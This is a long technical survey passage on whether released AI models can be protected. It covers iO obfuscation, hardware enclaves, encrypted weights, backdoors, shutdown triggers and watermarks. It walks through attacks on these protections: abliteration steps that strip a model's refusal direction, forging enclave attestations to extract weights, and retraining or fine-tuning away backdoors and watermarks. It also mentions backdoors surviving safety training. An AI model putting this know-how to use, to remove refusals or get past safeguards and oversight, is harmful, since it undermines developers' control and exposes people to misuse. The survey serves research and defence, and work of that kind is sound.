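The proof needs something like $g$, an equivalent program from which nobody can extract $M$. It is hard to see what that program would be, because every request has a valid signature, and any equivalent program will return $M$'s answer when given the request and its signature. A proof would have to use the fact that the attacker can't produce those signatures.

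*Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2022) gives an argument of this kind for a different purpose. It proves that someone could release a model that fits its training examples perfectly while hiding whether it is right about anything else. The proof assumes iO and a signature scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature.

Let $P$ be a program and $s$ a signature that the attacker has never seen. Let $P'$ be the same program, except that it returns nothing on inputs containing $s$. These are different functions, so iO doesn't directly cover them. For each position $i$, we can write a third program that behaves like $P$ if the $i$-th bit of $s$ is 1 and like $P'$ if it is 0. We can write it without knowing $s$, because the program can read $s$ from the input whenever it matters. The third program is equivalent to either $P$ or $P'$, so an attacker who could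 tell obfuscations of $P$ and $P'$ apart could work out which, and so learn the $i$-th bit. Doing this for every bit would forge the signature, so the obfuscations must look alike. By switching off one signature after another, Moitra and colleagues arrive at a program that works only on the examples the attacker has already seen.

A similar argument for OML would show that the obfuscated program gives an attacker nothing beyond the approved answers, as the second theorem requires. But in *Spoofing Generalization*, the known examples are a random set fixed before the obfuscation, while an OML attacker reads the program first and then chooses which requests to submit. The inputs also have to carry a bundle of signatures on short hashes, which keeps the number of switching steps manageable. The program has to be large enough to store every example the attacker might know, so an OML owner would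 have to choose $N$ before release. The published proof doesn't establish the second theorem, though it may well be true in some form.

This technique doesn't work for ordinary refusals. It works for $P$ and $P'$ because they differ only on inputs containing a string that the attacker can't produce. But a model that refuses to share information and a model that lacks it respond differently to jailbreaks, which anyone could type.

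Program size would be a problem even with a complete proof. Muraleedharan and colleagues describe an early line of iO constructions whose output grew roughly as the eleventh power of the original program's size, which was later reduced to the fifth power. At the fifth power, ignoring constants, a program of a thousand gates becomes one of about $10^{15}$ gates.

### Hiding without a proof

Developers who want to hide a model today can scramble it with ordinary software obfuscation. Cheng and colleagues describe interleaving the signature check with the network's layers, shuffling its blocks and adding dead code. This adds almost no running time, but they expect a dedicated team of reverse engineers to break it eventually.

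Other researchers leave the weights open and hide only the refusal mechanism, to stop abliteration, an attack that needs no training. The attacker runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averages its intermediate values for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $r$ that the model uses to signal refusal. The attacker then replaces each weight matrix $W$ that can write along this direction with $(I - rr^{\top})W$, so the model can no longer send the signal.

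Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that the model signals refusal with random substitute values, and adjusts later layers to recognise them. On Llama-3-8B, abliteration lowered a refusal score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma-2-9B, the score after abliteration was −16.0 without the defence and −1.3 with it, but the defence also cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 56 to 34 per cent. The defence is useless if the original weights are already public.

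Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead train the model until harmful and harmless prompts overlap along $r$, while keeping its refusals and ordinary answers the same. An attacker who subtracts the averages then gets little usable signal. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this defence had the best average score of the seven compared against four weight-editing attacks and prefilling. They didn't test fine-tuning on harmful examples, which they treat as a separate threat. That is a serious omission for a released model, because an attacker can fine-tune it without finding $r$.

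### Enclaves and encrypted weights

In a hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, the processor stops everyone, including the machine's administrator, from reading or altering what runs inside. It also signs a statement of which software it has loaded, a procedure called remote attestation. The model's owner can distribute encrypted weights and send the key only to enclaves running the approved program. If the hardware is secure, users can neither read nor edit the weights. As Cheng and colleagues note, the program inside can also limit the number of queries. Obfuscated software can't enforce such a limit by itself, because its holder can always start again from a fresh copy.

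Commercial enclaves were once available only on ordinary processors, which was a serious obstacle for large models. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists support for enclaves on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, and reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell enclaves to protect proprietary weights on customers' own premises. NVIDIA has also extended the protection to a full rack of 72 Rubin chips. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin offering the Rubin platform in the second half of 2026.

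Enclaves now slow models only slightly if the software suits them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured models on B200 chips, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found slowdowns of 13 to 27 per cent on the B300, although the chip's own calculations ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed. They attribute most of the loss to the protected traffic between the main processor and the graphics chip, and changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test. All four researchers work for confidential computing companies, and none of them tried to break into the enclaves.

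Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *TEE.fail*) built a device for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. With it they extracted Intel's attestation keys from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. This let them forge attestations, and they passed NVIDIA's check while running workloads with no protection. Intel told them it can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update.

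Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope, which is reasonable for a data centre whose operator guards the machines. With a downloaded model, the operator may be the attacker. A forged attestation could trick the model's owner into sending the key to an unprotected machine, and one person who did this could publish the decrypted weights. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that the hardware is in a secure data centre. This keeps attackers away from the memory but prevents users from running the model on their own computers.

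Fully homomorphic encryption needs no trusted hardware. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the OML version, the user runs a model with encrypted weights, and the owner decrypts the output if the request had permission. Cheng and colleagues estimate that this makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between almost three hours and more than eleven days.

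The scheme also needs proof that the encrypted output came from an honest run of the model, though the proposal lists this safeguard as optional. Without it, a user could submit one of the encrypted weights in place of an answer, and the owner would decrypt it and send it back.

For immediate use, Cheng and colleagues settle for detecting misuse afterwards. Their OML 1.0 trains secret prompts and responses into the model as fingerprints, and inspectors send these prompts to public services that may be running the model without permission. If a service skips authorisation for a fraction $\alpha$ of its requests, inspectors using $n$ fingerprints detect it with probability $1 - (1-\alpha)^n$, which is 99.5 per cent when $\alpha$ is 10 per cent and $n$ is 50. This method cannot detect someone who runs the model privately, because inspectors cannot query it.

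### What users give up

In OML, open access means roughly that people can run a model on their own machines without seeing how it works, as they can with a compiled program. This is much less than a released model offers now, because researchers couldn't examine the weights for flaws or hidden behaviours, and users couldn't freely adapt the model to a new language or a specialist task. Software obfuscation prevents inspection in practice, at least until someone breaks it. Enclaves and encrypted weights also make users depend on the owner for keys, and with homomorphic encryption they depend on the owner for every answer. The defences against abliteration still let users inspect, adapt and run the model without the owner, so attackers can fine-tune it too.

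An owner could restore some of the lost flexibility by putting fine-tuning inside the hidden program. Users would supply training examples along with their prompts and get answers from the adapted model without seeing its weights. But the examples would be part of the program's input, so a harmful training set would be another kind of jailbreak, which the hidden program would have to detect and reject.

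## Can a hidden behaviour still be removed?

Hiding a whole model is still impractical, but a developer may want to hide only one behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. Most research treats a backdoor as a threat that a dishonest supplier plants and a customer wants to remove. A developer could also plant one as a safeguard, such as a shutdown command, which an attacker would then try to remove. Because the attacker plants the backdoor in the first case and tries to remove it in the second, this section uses the terms "planter" and "remover" instead of "attacker" and "defender".

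### Backdoors that no test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one. A tester with query access can only send inputs and read the outputs, while one with full inspection can also read every weight.

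Under query access, a planter can put an undetectable backdoor into any model $h$. The planter treats part of each input as a possible digital signature $\sigma$, and releases

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is most of the input and $y$ is one bit that selects the answer the planter wants. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, even by studying the code. But anyone who reads the code may notice the signature checker and delete it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that obfuscation might make the checker harder to remove without breaking the model, but they consider iO's guarantee too weak to make the backdoor undetectable under full inspection.

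Their backdoors that do survive full inspection work only in certain simple networks. One kind, based on random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. Training sets only the output layer. Each hidden unit computes

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)$$

where $g_i$ is a random vector and $b_i$ a random shift. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses the sign of every unit and so reverses the model's yes-or-no answer. Spotting the pattern in the weights would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. This secret doesn't survive much use, however. Anyone who sees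 an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get $s$.

In a talk in October 2025, Aaronson said that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had pointed out technical issues with the 2022 paper, and that clarifying them would take further work. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes one such issue and credits it to Christ and Gunn. In the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that manipulate the model even more strongly than the key does. The key therefore gives its owner no special power, and strangers could set off a safeguard with this flaw. The flaw doesn't contradict the proof of undetectability.

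Bogdanov and colleagues avoid the problem with a different kind of backdoor. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $A$ with $n$ columns and far fewer rows, $m$, and training leaves this layer unchanged. The planter chooses a secret key $z$, a vector whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and draws the rows of $A$ so that each has a dot product with $z$ close to zero. Then $A(x+z) \approx Ax$, so the model gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$ although the two inputs differ in every position. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

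Planting a known vector leaves little trace because honest matrices of this shape also contain such vectors, though nobody knows what they are. Even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish honest models from those with a planted vector with an advantage of only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof requires whole-number inputs from a limited range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Ordinary language models train their first layer too, so the result doesn't cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a 2024 construction that uses iO to plant backdoors in some language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

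None of these proofs rules out removal. In both the cosine network and the matrix network, a remover can draw a new random first layer and retrain the rest. The old key then stops working because it has no special relationship to the new weights. The remover needs the resources to retrain the network, but doesn't need to know what the key was or whether it existed.

### Persistence under gradient descent

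The 2022 paper treats staying power as a separate property, which it calls persistence. A network with weights $w$ is persistent for a loss $\ell$ if

$$\nabla \ell(w) = 0$$

Ordinary fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. If every gradient is zero, fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged, however many steps it runs.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert any neural network into one that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss, meaning that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. They run three copies of the network side by side and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit's threshold is 1.5 yes votes, but any value between 0 and 3 would give the same result because the copies agree. A small change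 to any single weight therefore has no effect on the output, so every gradient is zero. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

This theorem does not depend on secrecy, so it would apply equally to a network that refuses some requests. It proves that the behaviour survives any amount of fine-tuning, but only by gradient descent on the network exactly as the planter delivered it. A gradient measures the effect of changing one weight slightly while the others stay fixed. Someone who edits the weights directly can change two copies of the network at once, or delete two copies and the vote. Deleting them leaves the original network with its original gradients. The defence would also prevent legitimate users from adapting the model, and a user whose fine-tuning changed nothing would soon suspect that something was wrong with it.

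The signature backdoor can persist in a less drastic way. Fine-tuning examples almost never contain a valid signature, so the checker stays inactive throughout training. With suitable gates, the gradients inside the checker are zero while the rest of the model continues to learn. Secrecy helps the behaviour survive here because the remover can't write examples that activate it. A refusal can't be protected this way, since anyone can write a prompt that the model declines. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors that survive full inspection can also be made persistent.

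### Washing a model without finding the dirt

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to remove backdoors without first detecting them. People wash their hands without checking for germs for the same reason: washing removes any that are there and otherwise does no harm. The paper's main tool is random self-reduction, which replaces one particular question with random questions of the same kind.

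Vafa (2026), in the lecture *Backdoors in ML*, illustrates this with a calculator that has occasional bugs. Suppose you need 595 + 1431, which may be one of the sums it gets wrong. You can pick a random number, such as 208, add it to the first number and subtract it from the second, and ask for 803 + 1223 instead. The correct total is still 2026. You then repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer. If the bugs are rare and scattered, you will almost certainly get the right total without finding out which sums are faulty.

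A planter wouldn't scatter errors at random, so the method also has to handle errors in the worst possible places. Vafa shows how to do this for polynomials, and the simplest case is a straight-line rule. Let the true function $f$ be linear, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime, and let the model $M$ be wrong on at most one input in six. To find $f(x^*)$, the remover picks a random $b$ and computes

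$$2M(x^* + b) - M(x^* + 2b)$$

Since $f$ changes by the same amount with each step of $b$, this equals $f(x^*)$ whenever both of the model's answers are right. Each of $x^*+b$ and $x^*+2b$, taken separately, is a completely random input, so the model's answer to each is wrong with probability at most one sixth, wherever the planter put the errors. Both answers are therefore right at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes the result reliable. The remover never sends $x^*$ to the model, so a trigger hidden in $x^*$ has no effect.

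Local mitigation corrects a model's answers one at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to functions of real numbers that are close to linear or polynomial. In the linear case, the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch requires more examples as $n$ grows. But the method can magnify the model's small errors by a factor of about $n$, and whoever planted the hidden behaviour can still steer the corrected answer within that margin. A refined version prevents systematic steering if the noise in the true data isn't malicious.

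Global mitigation produces a whole clean model. It applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an odd number of the inputs in some group are "yes". Suppose every parity with a nonzero weight in the true function has a weight of at least $\tau$. Those parities must then have weights of at least $\tau/2$ in any sufficiently accurate model, whatever backdoor it contains. The remover finds them by querying the model with a standard algorithm, then discards the model and estimates the weights again from honest examples, so the planter has no useful influence over the result.

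Both methods need only query access, but they work only if the model is accurate on average and the true function belongs to a known, simple family. The remover can check the first condition with a modest number of examples but generally has to take the second on trust. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. Vafa lists as an open question whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense. Chatbots have no comparable guarantee yet, because nobody knows how to recover the right answer to one prompt from the answers to random others.

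Where the method works, it would also defeat some refusals. If $M$ refused to answer $x^*$ but answered almost everything else, the formula above would still recover $f(x^*)$ from the permitted answers.

A cruder alternative is smoothing, which averages the model's answers to slightly altered versions of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that smoothing neutralises triggers that change the input much less than these alterations do. A planter who knows how large the alterations will be can use a larger trigger.

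### Aaronson's argument and the missing definition

Aaronson concludes that a backdoor can be undetectable and still be removable. In his example of a hidden shutdown command, the wrapper and the retrained successor both work without anyone having to find the command in the weights.

The wrapper depends on the shutdown being easy to detect. If the trigger only turned one rejected loan into an approved one, the output would look normal, and the wrapper would have to detect the trigger as it arrived. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game. The planter chooses a function, receives a random input to serve as the trigger, and changes the function's output on that input while keeping it the same on almost all others. The remover then gets either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with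 the trigger, and must work out which pair it has.

The remover can provably win efficiently whenever the functions come from an efficiently learnable class. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, spotting the trigger takes no longer than running the tree once. But if the planter may use any program of reasonable size, then under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), no efficient remover can win reliably, even with the full code. Some triggers would therefore get past every practical wrapper that looks for them. Retraining can still remove these triggers, because a successor that learns only from ordinary examples has no way to pick them up.

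Retraining costs money and may reduce capability. This raises a question that Aaronson poses as a research problem, namely how to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up more capability than it is willing to lose. The usual definition of removal resistance includes a budget and a test of usefulness, but its safety score assumes that someone can observe the behaviour. For a backdoor, a referee would have to hold the trigger and try it on the program the remover returns. The definition would also have to say whether wrappers count as removal. If they do, no backdoor with an obvious effect can qualify. If a comparable model without the backdoor can already be downloaded, the remover can switch to it and lose almost nothing.

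### Triggers that come from training examples

The cryptographic backdoors put their secret directly into the weights or the random draws. Developers more often teach a model a behaviour through examples, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits how well they can protect a trigger. If a training run installs a trigger rule using only labelled examples, anyone with as many examples of the same kind can repeat the run and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the training can't install it.

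Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a high number in a single secret position. The planter's models detected it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and models trained to reconstruct the rule reached 85 to 93 per cent. In another version, the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights. Both sets of models scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although the planter's had memorised most of their training examples.

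The theorem assumes that the remover already has labelled examples of the trigger, but a remover may well not have them for an unused shutdown command. Kaneko also tested a search method that starts from the model alone and looks for strings likely to produce the hidden response. When the trigger was one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having true labels. With three to eight strings, it generally took about three times as many examples, and with ten it usually failed within the limit of 10,000. The search requires knowing the hidden response, but a remover could probably guess what a shutdown looks like. A short command that a developer installs by fine-tuning may therefore be fairly easy to recover.

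Kaneko limits these results to reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. Someone who knows the rule can filter out matching inputs or fine-tune the model to ignore them.

### Removing what you can't measure

Let $R$ be any efficient removal procedure, and suppose that a clean model $M$ and a backdoored model $\tilde M$ are indistinguishable under full inspection. Then $R(M)$ and $R(\tilde M)$ must be indistinguishable too, since otherwise running $R$ and testing the result would detect the backdoor. A remover who can't reconstruct the trigger therefore can't use any efficient test to find out whether $R$ worked. $R$ may still have removed the backdoor completely, as it does when it replaces the random first layer and retrains the rest.

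Without a proof that the procedure works, the remover has to guess how much fine-tuning is enough. Too much wastes money and may damage the model, while too little may leave the backdoor in place. Kaneko cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived later safety training. Only someone with the trigger can check whether the backdoor is gone, so the remover can't, but the developer could download the altered model and test it in seconds.

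An attacker removing refusals doesn't have this problem, because any prompt the model declines can serve as a test. They can compare several methods on the same prompts, keep the one that does the least damage, and stop as soon as the model complies.

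## Can a behaviour be proved unremovable when its code is public?

Cryptographers have proved that, for some programs, an attacker with the full code can't remove a particular behaviour without ruining the program. The proofs concern watermarks, such as a buyer's name that the owner can later read from a copy of the program. The earliest theorems about software watermarks were discouraging, but they showed what a successful scheme would have to do differently.

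### An obfuscator that removes watermarks

Barak and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as two procedures that share a secret key $K$. The marking procedure embeds a message $m$ in a program $C$, and the extraction procedure reads the message back. The marked program must compute exactly the same function as $C$, and the extraction procedure must almost never find a mark in an unmarked program.

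The difficult part is defining what it means for a mark to resist removal, because an attacker who can learn a program's function by querying it can always write a new, unmarked program for that function. The definition therefore requires that an attacker with the marked code have almost no better chance of producing an equivalent, unmarked program than someone with only query access has of producing any equivalent program.

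If one-way functions exist, no scheme meets this definition. The proof reuses the programs used to prove that virtual black boxes are impossible. Anyone can reconstruct the source code of these programs from any equivalent program. An attacker given a marked version can therefore reconstruct the unmarked original. Someone who can only query the program can't write an equivalent one, so the attacker does much better than the definition permits.

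That theorem requires watermarking to fail only for a few strange programs. Barak and colleagues have a further result that covers every program and uses the weakest requirement for a watermark they could think of. They call a scheme occasional if, for each efficient attacker, there is at least one program and message for which the attacker's chance of failure isn't negligible. They prove that occasional watermarking and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) cannot both exist.

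The proof uses the obfuscator $O$ as a watermark remover:

1. Take any program $C$ and mark it to get $M$. Then add useless padding to the original $C$ until it is as long as $M$, and call the result $C'$.
2. $M$ and $C'$ have the same size and compute the same function, so no efficient test can distinguish $O(M)$ from $O(C')$.
3. Run the owner's extraction procedure on $O(C')$. Nobody ever marked $C'$, so the procedure almost never finds a mark.
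4. Run the same procedure on $O(M)$. If it found the mark noticeably more often, it would be a test that distinguishes $O(M)$ from $O(C')$, which contradicts step 2.

So $O(M)$ still does everything that $M$ did, but the owner can almost never read the mark. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know that the program was marked. A mark that leaves the function unchanged can exist only in how the code is written. The slow obfuscator, for example, discards this by replacing every program with the alphabetically first equivalent one.

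Better hiding therefore defeats this kind of mark. Vendors had hoped for the opposite when they planned to mark each copy of a program and then obfuscate it. The result doesn't threaten refusals, because a refusal is part of what a model computes and an obfuscator would preserve it.

### Marks that change the function slightly

The proof fails if the marked program may differ from the original on even a few inputs, because $M$ and $C'$ then compute different functions and iO's guarantee doesn't cover them. Barak and colleagues noticed this and suggested that obfuscation might then help the owner, who could change the program's output on one random input and obfuscate the program to hide the change.

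*Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015) gave the first scheme of this kind with a proof against every efficient removal strategy. The scheme marks pseudorandom functions and assumes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The marked program gives wrong outputs on so few inputs that a user would never notice. An attacker who has the marked program can't produce an unmarked one that is correct on even a small fraction of inputs. Anyone can check a program for a mark, but only the owner can add one.

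Later schemes managed without iO. Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions*, need only ordinary public-key encryption, and they explain the idea with a simplified version. Let $f_s$ be a puncturable function with key $s$. The owner picks a secret random input $z$ and defines

$$F(x) = \bigl(f_s(x),\ c\bigr), \qquad c = \text{an encryption of } z \text{ and } f_s(z)$$

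Every output carries the same encrypted note $c$, which only the owner can decrypt. To mark the program, the owner replaces $s$ with a punctured key, which computes $f_s$ correctly everywhere except at $z$. To check a suspect program, the owner runs it on random inputs, decrypts the note to learn $z$ and the correct value $f_s(z)$, and runs the program on $z$. A wrong answer means the program carries the mark.

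An attacker can try to remove the mark in two ways. Damaging the note would stop the owner from finding $z$, but the note is part of every output, so a program without it no longer computes $F$. Repairing the answer at $z$ would make the program look unmarked, but the attacker would have to predict $f_s(z)$. The punctured key gives no useful information about that value, and the attacker can't decrypt the copy in the note. The mark survives even if the attacker spoils almost all of the program's outputs, as long as a modest fraction stay correct. The full scheme adds another layer of encryption, because a note that never changes would show that $F$ isn't random. An unusual weakness of the scheme is that whoever holds the decryption key can break every function in the family, marked or not.

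### Why the function must be hard to learn

These proofs work only for functions that nobody can learn from queries. Quach and colleagues give tax-return software as an example of a program that can't usefully carry such a mark. An attacker could run the marked program on many sample returns, work out the rules and write a new program. The samples would almost certainly miss the one secret input where the marked program gives a wrong answer, so the new program would give the correct answer for that input and have no mark. A pseudorandom function prevents this attack because seeing a billion of its outputs doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

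A language model is much more like tax software than like a pseudorandom function. Distillation can produce a usable copy, and a mark on one secret prompt would probably be lost. The owner has a better chance with a mark that appears in nearly all of the model's text, since a copy may learn the mark along with everything else. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which models trained on watermarked text learned to produce it themselves.

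### The removal game for language models

Most watermarks for language models are a step in the program that picks each next token (a word or word fragment). Someone who runs a released model can simply leave out that step, so the owner has to put the mark into the weights. Christ and colleagues define what it would take for such a mark to be unremovable as a game between an owner and an attacker:

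1. The owner generates a secret key.
2. The owner takes an original model $x$ and uses the key to make a marked version, $x_{\text{wat}}$.
3. The attacker receives $x_{\text{wat}}$ and returns a model $x'$.
4. The attacker wins if the owner's detector finds no mark in $x'$ and the loss of quality, $L(x, x')$, is no more than an agreed limit $\ell$.

The mark is unremovable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

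Their scheme changes only the last layer of the model, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score that the model then converts into a probability. In some models this layer includes a bias for each token, a fixed number that raises or lowers the token's score in every context. The owner adds to each bias a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The list of these random numbers, $\Delta$, is the secret key, so only the owner knows which tokens the marked model is slightly more or less likely to produce.

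To test a model's weights, the owner subtracts the original biases from the model's biases and checks how closely the difference lines up with $\Delta$. If the attacker has added a further change $u$ to the released biases, the score is

$$(\Delta + u)\cdot\Delta = \|\Delta\|^2 + u\cdot\Delta$$

For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, $\|\Delta\|^2$ is about $\varepsilon^2 n$, and the attacker needs $u\cdot\Delta$ to cancel most of it. Subtracting $\Delta$ would do this with a change of length about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, the same as the owner made to embed the mark, but an attacker who doesn't know $\Delta$ has to guess a direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any guess is nearly at right angles to $\Delta$, so $u\cdot\Delta$ is typically only about $\varepsilon\|u\|$ in magnitude, and is as likely to strengthen the mark as to weaken it. Cancelling $\varepsilon^2 n$ with a typical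 guess therefore requires a $u$ of length about $\varepsilon n$. Allowing for lucky guesses, Christ and colleagues prove that removal requires a change of order $\varepsilon n/\sqrt{\log n}$.

The ratio of the two lengths is $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. Ignoring constants, a vocabulary of $n = 50{,}000$ tokens gives a ratio of about 68 with natural logarithms, or about 57 with base 2. These are rough estimates of the scale of the attacker's disadvantage, not measurements.

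The proof assumes that, to an attacker who has seen the released biases, the original biases are equally likely to lie in any direction from them. Some assumption about the attacker's knowledge is unavoidable, because an attacker who knew enough about good text could ignore the released model and train a new one. The proof also measures quality by the distance between the attacker's biases and the original ones, which is a rough substitute for usefulness. For example, adding the same large number to every bias would leave the model's probabilities unchanged but count as a severe loss of quality.

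### Reading the mark from text

An owner often has only some suspicious text. The detector then adds up the random numbers in $\Delta$ for each distinct token in the text. In ordinary text the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel, but in marked text the total grows with the number of distinct tokens.

The proof for this detector is narrower than the one for weights. It covers only attackers who alter the last-layer biases and nothing else. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who made any other successful change could use the result to learn which biases to alter, but they leave a proof to future work. The theorem also requires text with many distinct tokens. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, its guarantee becomes meaningful only at about 125 distinct tokens. The responses in their experiments were about 300 tokens long, and most had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

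The experiments used OPT, a now-outdated family of language models from 2022. At $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80 per cent of marked responses from the version with 1.3 billion parameters. Christ and colleagues then attacked the 6.7-billion version by adding more random noise to its biases. When this noise was as strong as the mark, detection stayed above 80 per cent for $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.6. With noise twice as strong and $\varepsilon = 1$, the detector still caught at least half of the responses, but another language model scored the text's quality at zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

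These results fit the theorem, but the theorem handles random noise better than any other attack, because the noise is chosen without using any information about the original model. A real attacker can use more effective attacks.

### Models with no bias to hide in

Many popular models have no last-layer bias. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard code for the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families switches it off. An owner could add a bias layer to hold the mark, but the attacker would then know that every original bias was zero, which removes all the uncertainty the proof depends on. Deleting the added layer takes one edit and restores the original model perfectly, as deleting a signature check does.

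One could try to avoid this by adding noise to the model's existing weights, but then the attacker must not have the original weights, from this developer or anyone else. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) state in *OpenStamp* that their own scheme, which changes the matrix that produces the token scores, can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

### What fine-tuning does to the marks

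Fine-tuning removes watermarks from a model's text much more easily than random noise does. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B the bias layer it lacks, added Christ and colleagues' watermark, and fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text. A detector set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of unmarked texts caught 98 per cent of marked texts before fine-tuning and 24 per cent after 500 steps.

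The model's text didn't get worse. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and lower is better. So by any practical measure of quality, the attacker won the removal game against a scheme that later papers call "Unremovable". This doesn't contradict the theorem, because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, which the proof for text doesn't cover. The training data also give the attacker information that the proof assumes they lack. Ordinary text uses tokens at their natural frequencies, so each training step pushes the model away from the owner's secret preferences, even though the attacker never learns them.

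An experiment by Xue and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a model that had a different mark, which also makes a model favour certain tokens. The mark survived fine-tuning on text that carried it, but not on ordinary text.

Whether a mark survives also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, so it needs fewer computing resources. It doesn't directly change the last-layer bias, and in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues the detector still caught 94 per cent of marked texts after 500 steps of LoRA, but only 62 per cent after 2,500. None of the five marks they tested survived all the ordinary changes that users make to released models.

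Newer marks last longer but have no comparable proof. Christ and colleagues' mark favours the same tokens in every context, which makes it easier for an attacker to work out which ones from the model's output. OpenStamp divides contexts into about 250 groups by meaning and favours different tokens in each. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on web text with LoRA for 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. All the marks faded, but OpenStamp remained easier to detect than the three older ones, including Christ and colleagues'.

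Training the models to follow instructions, which is very common for released models, changed the comparison. The table gives the share of marked texts that each detector caught after this training, with 1 per cent of unmarked texts wrongly flagged.

| Model and type of text | Mark of Christ and colleagues | OpenStamp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, news articles | 96.5% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, answers to instructions | 70.7% | 69.9% |
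| Mistral-7B, news articles | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| Mistral-7B, answers to instructions | 58.9% | 45.4% |

Both marks survived well in news articles, which the training hadn't targeted. In answers to instructions, the older mark did about as well as OpenStamp on one model and better on the other. But Bakshi and colleagues had to add the bias layer to use the older mark, so an attacker who looked at the architecture could skip the training and delete the layer.

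They also tested an attacker who erases OpenStamp's last layer and retrains it from scratch. After 800 million tokens of training, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. Replacing the layer therefore takes a lot of compute, but an attacker would have little reason to do it when fine-tuning the existing layer weakens the mark and keeps the model working.

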